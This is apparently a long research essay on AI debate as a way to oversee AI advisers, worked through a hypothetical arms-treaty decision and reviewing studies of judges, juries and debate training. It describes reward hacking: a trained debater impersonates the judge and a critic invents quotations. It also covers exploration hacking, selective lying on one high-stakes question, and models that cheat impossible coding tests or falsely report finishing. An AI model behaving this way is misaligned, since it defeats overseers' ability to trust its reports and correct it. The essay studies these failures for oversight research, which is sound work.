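Here *K* is the number of jurors, *e* is each juror's error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, nine jurors give the same variance as 1.8 independent jurors, and no number of jurors can match more than two independent ones. Using different kinds of AI model doesn't reliably solve this, according to both *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026).

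Even a jury with independent errors is vulnerable if the debaters can choose the questions. With a 2 percent error rate, the jury would get about four out of 200 questions wrong. A debater who knows the jurors well enough to find those four can try to end the debate on one of them. The jury makes such questions rarer and harder to find, but its average error rate still doesn't measure how often a skilled debater will win dishonestly.

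A's cabinet would make a poor jury, since its members' errors are unlikely to be independent. A could add historians, engineers and former diplomats, but they would need access to secret evidence. Even then, they could all be wrong about an undeclared site if B had hidden it from every source they use. Drawing the jurors by lot after the debate would at least stop the debaters from writing for particular people, but A can't do this when the law gives the decision to one person.

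### A leader whose views are on record

Suppose A's head of government judges the treaty debate alone and has said for years that B breaks its promises. The debaters have read every speech, so they have a good idea of where the judge's errors are likely to be, whereas in Irving's model nobody knows this.

The judge's starting belief can change the result. The seven facts from the earlier example raised the panel's estimate of compliance from 50 to 80 percent. If she starts at 20 percent, the same facts raise her estimate only to 50 percent, even if she weighs each of them correctly. Nobody can point to a false statement in that debate. Her low starting point might be a prejudice or might reflect long experience with B, and without ground truth nobody can settle which.

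She may also weigh some facts badly. If her speeches suggest that she takes military threats very seriously, Bob may expect her to give the general's speech a weight of 1.5 instead of 0.3. He will then present the general's speech before the chip order, although the order has a weight of 1.2 and is much better evidence.

Alice can argue that B is more reliable than the leader thinks, which means disputing something the leader has said in public many times. Or she can accept the leader's view and argue that A should sign because B will cheat and inspectors will catch the cheating. Bob can attack the second argument by pointing out that inspectors visit only declared sites. But he has no reason to question the premise that B will cheat, because it helps his case. If the premise is false, neither debater will correct it, and the leader may make the right decision while believing something untrue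 about B. That belief could affect how she responds to the first late report or ambiguous satellite image.

It is unclear how much this kind of tailoring adds to an argument's effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two studies. In the first, from 2024, messages an AI system had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, while the second, from 2025, found only small effects. Neither result shows what debaters could do with a politician's complete public record. The techniques in the detective debates worked without tailoring.

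A government could look for tailoring without knowing the right answer to the treaty question. Before assigning sides, it could ask each AI system which side it would defend before an unnamed judge, then ask fresh copies the same question with descriptions of several leaders who hold different views. If the system's choice changes with the leader, that choice depends on the audience as well as the evidence. The test is less reliable for a real treaty, because a capable system may recognise the country and guess who the unnamed judge is.

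## What experiments with judges have measured

A debate can still help a leader with fixed views if the arguments move her towards the truth. Experimenters measure this by holding debates on questions with known answers and counting how often judges choose correctly. If a question has two possible answers, random guessing is right 50 percent of the time on average.

### A text that the judge cannot read

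The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and a two-turn follow-up. Judges could skim the passage for a limited time and read one or two turns of argument. The arguments did not make them more accurate.

Michael and colleagues used human debaters, hid the passage from the judge, let the debaters quote from it, and allowed longer debates. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in a similar set-up. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. For weaker AI judges, the figures were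 76 and 48 percent.

In this set-up, called information asymmetry, the debaters see a source that the judge cannot. An honest debater can therefore help the judge simply by quoting the sentence that settles the question. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the source too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking it better.

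*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks in which the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, such as mathematics, programming and logic. On these tasks, AI judges were not consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone.

In the treaty case, the gains measured in experiments with a hidden text are most relevant to long records, such as the meter logs from B's declared sites.

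### Judges who start with a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested judges who already had opinions on COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. They gave the judges factual claims, such as that cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. Each judge said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. The judges then questioned either two debating copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, or a single copy acting as a consultant. The AI systems had scientific sources to cite. After three rounds, the judges answered again.

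The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after, from 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its measured lead over consultancy was three times as large among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started out right kept the right answer only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for sceptics in the same position. Debate's 4.7-point lead among sceptics is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference in its lead between the two groups.

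The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for climate claims and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percent across the two subjects.

Judges were also less overconfident after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where lower is better. However, a judge who had said "70 percent" after every debate would have scored 0.21, so even after debates, the judges' confidence didn't reliably indicate which of their verdicts were right.

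The study also offers a little evidence on tailored arguments. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the claims while imitating the human participants, including their ages, politics and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing and 77.3 percent when they did not, so knowing the judge did not help the dishonest debater more than the honest one. But a model imitating a sceptic may give up a belief more easily than a real sceptic would.

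In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions, such as quantum computers and artificial embryos. After exclusions, their five experiments included 507 people, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy. In one example, judges first said whether anyone had ever built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s. In the true account, the government banned supersonic passenger flights, while in the false one it funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one account in three short turns.

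Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among the 92 people who judged the statement they had read about. Nineteen of them switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, sixteen switched to the right answer and eighteen switched away, so accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than after debates.

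The debate group happened to start below chance, so the two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, although the changes in their scores differ by 19. Carro and colleagues also asked 89 other people about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy was 58.4 percent, not significantly better than guessing, so it is unclear whether the judges had learned something general about the subject.

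The judges' initial beliefs still mattered after the debate. Of the 45 judges in the main debate group who began with a false belief about the general subject, 9 chose the right statement before the debate and 20 did afterwards. That is a large improvement, but more than half were still wrong. These judges had no stake in the history of supersonic flight, and a leader whose distrust of B is on record probably holds her view more firmly than they held theirs.

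### When a critic helps an AI judge

AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent with debate, though this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models already knew most of the facts, so debate added little. They also suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, because a judge of similar ability would gain little from their arguments and a much weaker one could not evaluate them. This explanation is tentative because they did not deliberately vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters.

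Elasky and colleagues looked for a more precise condition. In their version of debate, one AI system proposes its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison setup, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge sees the whole problem in both setups.

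The experiment used five pairs of models and scored how well the judge recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they had accepted without the critic.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said. One of these judges, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, did its own checking in at least 67 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31 percent with one.

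Elasky and colleagues present their rule as a hypothesis, and five pairs are too few to establish it. They have not tested it on subjects where a program can't check the answer. If it holds more widely, Bob's criticism should help the panel when an official can redo a disputed sum. But when he says B's leaders are insincere, even a conscientious panel has to treat his objection as testimony.

Rebuttals added little to the critic's first message. Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange in 94 to 99 percent of cases. On checkable questions, a government could therefore get most of the benefit of debate from a single independent critique. Rebuttals may matter more when an honest debater needs a turn to explain a misleading fact, such as the military convoy with hospital supplies.

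### What juries added

The case for juries rests mainly on calculations about independent errors, but Carro and colleagues tested juries using human judgments. They sorted 216 people who had judged debates alone into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted.

The share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it when votes were weighted by confidence, and from 43.1 to 62.5 percent when each member had one vote. Weighting gave 47 correct groups after the debate instead of 45, a difference too small to justify recommending it. Individual members improved by 13 points, so voting added perhaps 6 points to the gain from debate.

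Voting did not remove a shared error. In half the groups, most members began with a false belief about the general subject. Even with weighted votes, only 44 percent of those groups reached the right answer, compared with 86 percent of the others.

Discussion did not improve accuracy either. In another experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after.

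Discussion can make AI juries less accurate. Carro and colleagues put copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on panels together, instructing some to begin with a true belief and others with a false one. On panels of three, a judge who alone held the right answer abandoned it 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49 to 44 percent.

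Panels of different models did better, with discussion raising accuracy from 58 to 64 percent on panels of seven. Judges on these panels who were alone or outnumbered were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. The panels also had varied demographic profiles, so it is unclear whether the models or the profiles caused the improvement. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any of the methods.

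The panelists in the treaty case should each write down a verdict before anyone speaks. They lose nothing by doing so if the results hold, and it preserves a record of disagreement that discussion might erase.

### Letting the two sides agree

A debater who realises that the opponent is right has no reason to admit it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed this rule and told two AI systems to look for the truth together:

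1. Each system answers the question separately. The procedure begins only if they disagree.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. The exchange ends when they agree, or after five turns, and the judge then gives an answer.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of two strong models was right at the start. Two much weaker models served as judges. Averaged over all the combinations of judges, models and question sets, the results were:

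| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

With these weak judges, debate did worse than double consultancy, which has no rebuttals, so the rebuttals did harm. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations. But with a stronger judge, debate did better by about 3 points.

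The last row, which is not one of the methods that Jiang and colleagues proposed, shows that a judge who knew which model was generally better could have done slightly better by skipping the discussion and copying that model's answers. The judge also did very little to resolve disagreements. The two models agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and in the cases that the researchers counted, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607.

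The method therefore relies on the AI systems being honest, although debate is supposed to make that unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the systems follow their instructions. They also warn of "agreement traps", where the system with the right answer gives it up and both settle on the wrong one.

On a strategic question, nobody can tell an agreement trap from a genuine resolution. Two systems trained on mostly the same books and newspapers may agree that B will comply because both have absorbed the same mistaken view of its politics. Searching for a crux is still useful, even if the systems don't then agree. If Alice and Bob both say that their disagreement depends on whether satellites can detect a site of a certain size, A knows what to investigate this week.

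### What accuracy leaves out

A judge can score well without supervising the AI. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which a simple oversight method seemed to help people. They suggest that participants often answered questions themselves when they could and otherwise accepted what the AI told them.

Suppose a judge knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and an AI system is right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the judge knows the answer. The judge gets 79 right by answering those 30 and accepting the system's answers to the rest. The pair is more accurate than either alone because the judge can correctly answer some questions that the system gets wrong. If the system's accuracy improves to 98 percent, the judge adds less than one correct answer to what the system would get alone. If the system deliberately gives false answers to the 70 questions that the judge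 cannot answer, the judge will accept them all.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a different measure, the agent score difference, which compares the score an AI system gets for telling the truth with the score it gets for deceiving the judge. In the example, the difference is zero on the 70 questions where the judge accepts whatever the system says, even though the pair's overall accuracy looks good.

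Which measure matters depends on how people use the verdicts. A leader who wants advice on one treaty cares whether the verdict is right, while a developer who uses verdicts to train a system needs them to reward honesty more than deception, even if the judge is often wrong. Measuring either one requires knowing which statements were true.

Results from today's models may also not hold for stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) had weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate. They rated the systems on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score about ten times as many game points as the weaker one. At this gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate and at most 13.5 percent in the other games. The success rates fell further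 as the stronger system improved.

The games differ in many ways, so these figures do not prove that debate is four times as good as the alternatives. The decline matters more for strategic advice than this comparison does. A government would turn to AI debaters because they know more than its officials, and the officials become worse judges as that gap in knowledge grows.

### How far the results apply to the treaty

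The experiments differ from A's decision in at least six ways:

| Feature of the experiments | In the treaty decision | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| **A known answer.** Experimenters can score every verdict. | Someone can check power use now. B's compliance becomes clear later, if at all. | For most of the debate, nobody can tell whether it helped. |
| **Quotable evidence.** Debaters can cite a passage or a scientific article. | Records cover declared sites, and B controls much of the other evidence. | Gains should be smaller when no source settles the point. |
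| **Two options.** One statement is true and the other false. | A could sign, refuse, delay or ask for changes. | Both debaters may defend a poor choice. |
| **Neutral judges.** They may have opinions, but gain nothing from either answer. | Ministers have made promises and want to keep office. | Judges may resist good arguments more strongly. |
| **No time pressure.** Nobody has to decide by a deadline. | A must answer this week. | Unclear, because officials may still spend longer than the participants did. |
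| **Low stakes.** A wrong verdict costs the judge little or nothing. | A wrong verdict could start a race or allow B to cheat. | Unclear, since fear could make judges more careful or more rigid. |

Experimenters could close some of these gaps more easily than others, for example by setting deadlines, recruiting officials or offering four options. They have also begun testing opinionated judges, and debate helped the sceptics in the COVID-19 study as much as it helped the other participants. Sessions in that study averaged about 11 minutes, and the people who read debates for Carro and colleagues earned about £17 an hour, so a government could at least give its judges more time and more reason to judge carefully.

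The known answer is harder to do without, because researchers chose questions that had one. Rahman and colleagues kept only claims that reliable sources could verify, and tried to exclude those whose truth depends heavily on the date. "Will B comply for two years?" meets neither criterion. Carro and colleagues also required verifiable answers, explaining that the subjects people hold the strongest views on, such as divisive political issues, often have no objective answer to score against. Liu and colleagues used detective stories with known culprits. The study of subjective questions could measure only which debater persuaded the judge.

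In both studies with opinionated people, an AI system that argued for one side failed to improve judges' accuracy overall, and in the later study it made them much more confident. This danger of relying on a single advocate is the finding most likely to carry over to strategic questions. It seems to reflect how people respond to one-sided advice, so it probably applies to treaties as well as to masks and aircraft. The finding supports giving a leader who would otherwise hear one AI adviser a second one that argues the opposite. It does not show that debate is better than a balanced briefing from one honest adviser, because the consultants in these studies had to argue for whichever side they were given.

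Findings about the judge's conduct should also be useful, because a government can observe that conduct without knowing what B will do. It can see whether its officials checked a critic's claim or merely repeated it, and whether a minister changed sides only after learning that she was outnumbered. It can also test whether an AI critic spots errors in old intelligence assessments better than its officials do, though success on old cases would not guarantee success on the current one.

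The accuracy figures do not apply directly to strategic questions. A rise from 41 to 58 percent on questions about technology cannot be used to estimate how often a debate would lead A to the right decision. The gains in experiments with hidden passages do not apply to B's secret intentions, because those debaters had read the text that contained the answer. Researchers can score debates about forecasts once the outcomes are known, but no experiment of this kind can show that a judge has become more accurate about counterfactual questions or questions of value.

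## Whether honesty learned in training covers a single high-stakes decision

A developer could train debaters on strategic questions directly, but training needs a reward after every debate. The answers to these questions will come too late, if at all, so the reward has to be the judge's verdict. Alice can earn that reward either by being right or by telling the panel what it already believes about B.

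*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes training of this kind at Google DeepMind. Alice proposes an answer, Bob criticises it, and an AI judge's verdict is used directly as the training reward. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer from the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something prevents this, and they hope that Bob can.

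### Training against a weaker judge

In the accompanying paper, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) test this on competition mathematics. The problems have known answers, but the experimenters used the answers only to measure the effects of training, never to reward the debaters.

1. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solves a problem and shows her solution.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, criticises it within a limit of 50 to 150 words.
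3. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never receives any training, judges eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder.

A one-turn version leaves out Bob, and a three-turn version lets Alice reply to him. Another run replaced the judge with a program that checked Alice's answer, to estimate how well she could do with a perfect reward.

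| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, Alice alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge, Alice and Bob | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Adding Bob recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the judge and the answer checker. The gain is only two percentage points, from four runs with Bob and three without. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the last column. An answer key lets a developer stop training when Alice is at her best. Treaties have no answer key, so a developer who trains her on them can't tell when to stop and needs a method that does no harm if training runs too long.

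The decline without Bob is an example of reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit mistakes in its source of reward. Alice learned to insert comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90 percent of her solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete, and in almost all of them by 60 percent. During the same training run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob took part, Alice still used mathematical shortcuts, but she did not learn to impersonate the judge or Bob.

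The experimenters also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Three turns then worked better than two, and two better than one. Alice trained with the weakened judge and three turns was nearly as accurate as Alice trained with the normal judge and two. This is encouraging for a panel that knows less than its advisers, although the weakened judge was still given the whole mathematical problem.

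### What the critic learned

Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded him only for defeating Alice. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He found real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question.

Without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. They also describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics, in which the proposer, Alice's counterpart, became more accurate even as the critic exploited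 the judge with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and his lies do no direct harm because he is used only during training. But a leader who holds a debate over the treaty would hear Bob too. If she asks only for Alice's answer, she again relies on a single adviser and has to trust that training made Alice honest.

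Training Bob to be a truthful critic is difficult. In a separate test, the experimenters used the answer key to reward him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured. He improved slowly, although another version of the test showed that he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's decisions may have been too inconsistent for him to learn much from, or that the judge may have changed its initial verdict too rarely.

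### The safety case sketch, claim by claim

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on honesty learned through debate. They sketch a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use) for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works on a question in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

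The argument has four claims, and the last column applies them to the treaty:

| Claim | Support in the sketch | In the treaty decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to the equilibrium of the game. | Evidence that they are not avoiding strategies that would earn more | Nobody yet knows how to get this evidence for either use. |
| Near that equilibrium, the system is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε′. | A proof that debate imitates an exhaustive review, and evidence that such a review is mostly right | Nobody can check most of the review's conclusions. |
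| In use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε. | Debates on every answer, with regular retraining | Retraining may come after A has signed. |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. | Serious harm would take many bad actions | One bad answer may be enough. |

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, where a system deliberately avoids a successful strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, Bob might withhold a good objection to keep people from learning about it. One proposed test freezes Alice and keeps training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she had already found a strong strategy. The models could also simply fail to learn the game. The sketch was written with prover-estimator debate in mind, and the small models that Guan and Hou trained did not learn to play it well.

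For the second claim, developers could compare human judgements with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, but Buhl and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other subjects. In those subjects, developers could at least check whether judgements look roughly reasonable and avoid known biases. The exhaustive review might also miss truths that nobody can defend step by step, such as a faint pattern across thousands of diplomatic cables.

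The sketch allows for some errors and depends on continued training to keep them rare. Buhl and colleagues say that the third and fourth claims no longer hold when a few errors can cause great harm. They do not consider the argument strong with current techniques, even for the research agent.

### One percent of many tasks, and one decision

Suppose the developer has shown that the system is wrong on at most 1 percent of questions. That allows 100 errors over 10,000 small research tasks, which may be acceptable if people can find and correct most of the damage.

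In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a hostile system had chosen it to do the most harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run, and faking a convincing paper requires 50 bad ones. A 1 percent limit allows only 10, so the agent cannot fake the paper even if it chooses which 10 to take. But it may need only one bad action to mislead A about the treaty, and the limit would allow that.

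If errors fell at random, the system would have a 1 percent chance of being wrong about the treaty, a risk most leaders would accept from an adviser. But a dishonest system could answer 9,999 questions correctly and lie about the treaty. A would then be certain to get the wrong answer, even though the system's error rate would be 0.01 percent, a hundred times lower than the developer promised.

Testing is unlikely to reveal this. If a developer checks 300 of the 10,000 answers at random and finds no errors, that is good evidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. But the sample has only a 3 percent chance of including the treaty question, and even if it did, the developer would have no correct answer to check against.

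A formula in the sketch shows the same dependence on numbers. Let *D* be the most that one decision can cost, *T* the number of decisions, *k* the delay before the system learns from each decision, counted in decisions, and *e* the error rate that remains after training. Leaving out constant factors, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most about:

*D* × *k* × √*T* + *D* × *e* × *T*

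The first part covers mistakes the system makes while adapting to new questions, and the second covers errors that training never removed. With *k* = 1 and *e* = 1 percent, the limit averages 2 percent of *D* per decision over 10,000 decisions, but it is 101 percent of *D* for a single decision. Since the loss from one decision can't exceed *D* anyway, the formula doesn't rule out the maximum loss on a single treaty.

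Errors can also gather on questions such as B's intentions without any dishonesty, because a system trained on verdicts learns its judges' mistakes.

### Correcting the answer before acting on it

Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers correct the system earlier, by running debates and further training on candidate actions before it takes any of them. In the treaty case, the system might propose twenty recommendations, and A could run debates on all of them before choosing. The training signal is the panel's verdict, so A wouldn't have to wait to see whether B complies or cheats, but the training would correct only what the panel can recognise as wrong.

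Repeated checks have the same limit. In the sketch, the company uses a research paper only if it passes several separate debates. If a false paper has a 10 percent chance of passing each debate, and the results are independent, it has a 0.1 percent chance of passing three. But a recommendation that passes one debate because the whole panel trusts a forged document will probably pass the other two.

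Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when a mistake would be more serious, so the remaining errors matter little. This is less plausible against an adversary, because B has the most reason to deceive A about the facts that matter most.

A could instead make the decision less final by signing for six months, with the right to leave, and using the first inspections to decide whether to continue. This would replace one large commitment with several smaller ones and give A a chance to discover errors, provided that it would notice a breach at an undeclared site. A government deciding whether to start a war usually has no comparable trial period.

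### Training on questions that have answers

Developers could avoid relying on verdicts by training the system on questions with known answers and hoping that its honesty carries over. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this hope for AI systems that do safety research. It focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Advice on the treaty seems to fit this definition well.

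They distinguish the true task from a training proxy, which is a related task that is easier to supervise. If the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI system is honest, the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If the true task is to advise A on the treaty, the proxy might be to find breaches in the records of old agreements, or to make forecasts that can soon be checked. Nobody can directly measure how well the training carries over to the true task without a way to score that task.

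The best argument for this approach is that selective honesty is difficult, because a system that lies only when nobody can check has to recognise those occasions. Developers can make lying risky by including training questions that look impossible to check but have answers known only to them. A varied enough set of these questions would favour a system that is honest everywhere.

Habits may also spread between tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that an AI agent rewarded for tampering with the tests of its own code could become generally willing to let the ends justify the means. They see preventing this as debate's main contribution to alignment. If cheating spreads, honesty might too. In the mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and training with Bob still brought her to about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a mild test,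 because an instruction is easier to override than a learned habit.

Another of their results points the opposite way. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are specific to a kind of problem. A debater trained on meter logs might likewise learn what impresses A's officials and use it in a debate about B's intentions, where its knowledge of meters would not help.

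*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) identifies further obstacles that standard tests may leave out. The training data may contain a feature that is easier to notice than truth. In strategic questions, this could be whether an answer agrees with official policy. One kind of answer may also be much more common than the other, for example if most past agreements in the data held. Some tasks may be impossible.

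An adviser given an impossible task should say so. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests of recent models on programming, where success is usually easy to check. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These results show that training on checkable work has not yet made such systems reliably admit when they can't do a task, though they don't measure how often either model would invent an answer about B.

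Honesty would not be enough even if it carried over perfectly. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI systems are not secretly pursuing goals of their own, and still expect serious mistakes. In their example, ten research papers suggest that a new system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Someone who counts them as independent evidence will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods have no satisfactory way to combine pieces of evidence that share weaknesses. The stability condition in newer protocols limits how much damage related errors can do, but the panel cannot use it to determine how closely the errors are related.

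In physics, later experiments usually expose a mistake of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But an honest adviser with a mistaken theory of B's politics could give A ten sincere reasons to sign, and A might discover the mistake only after its laboratories had been idle for two years.

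## Testing debates on questions that resolve later

If A signs the treaty, it may learn within two years whether B kept the cap. That is too late to help this week's panel, but if someone recorded what the panel believed before and after the debate, A can use the answer to check whether the debate improved the panel's judgement.

### Scoring the panel before and after a debate

The Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues used for judges' confidence, also works for forecasts. If the panel gives an event the probability *p*, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then:

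Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and *ForecastBench* (2024), a regularly updated test of AI forecasters, treats 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecast.

Suppose the panel gives B a 60 percent chance of complying before the debate and 70 percent after it. The panel's score improves from 0.16 to 0.09 if B complies and worsens from 0.36 to 0.49 if B cheats.

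*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives a short proof that this score rewards honesty. If the true chance is *q*, the average score for saying *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. A panel that wants a good score should therefore report the probability it believes.

The average score over many questions can hide two opposite effects. Suppose half of a set of agreements will hold. Before any debate, the panel gives each a 50 percent chance and scores 0.25. After the debates, it gives half of them a 90 percent chance, and 70 percent of those hold. It gives the other half a 10 percent chance, and 30 percent of those hold. The score is still 0.25, because the debates helped the panel tell strong agreements from weak ones but also made it overconfident, and the two effects cancel. If A noticed this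 and read "90" as "70" and "10" as "30", the score would fall to 0.21.

A government should therefore check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, as well as the score. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) also points out that a decision that weighs a probability against costs needs the probability to be right. The panel's confidence can't replace this check. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in experiments by Carro and colleagues, its average confidence fell even in groups whose accuracy rose.

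A before-and-after comparison also needs a second group of officials who spend the same time on the same evidence without a debate. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the debate or the extra time helped.

### How many outcomes it takes

In the example above, suppose that 70 percent was exactly right. The debate did what it should, but B will still cheat three times in ten, and the debate will then look harmful. The debate improves the score by 0.07 if B doesn't cheat and worsens it by 0.13 if B does, so the average gain is only 0.01.

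The standard formula for a fair chance of detecting a gain (80 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level) is:

questions needed ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation of the change ÷ average gain)²

If the true chance is 70 percent on every question and the outcomes are independent, it gives:

| Debate moves the panel from | Average gain | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 65% to 70% | 0.0025 | about 2,600 |
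| 60% to 70% | 0.01 | about 660 |
| 50% to 70% | 0.04 | about 165 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov reach similar numbers for a different comparison. They estimate that it takes about 350 resolved predictions to show that a forecaster is better than market prices by 0.02, and about four times as many to show a difference of 0.01. For scale, the forecasting tournament that the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015 closed 498 questions in four seasons.

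Real strategic questions are also rarely independent. A change of government in B could decide twenty of them at once, and those twenty would then provide little more evidence than a single question.

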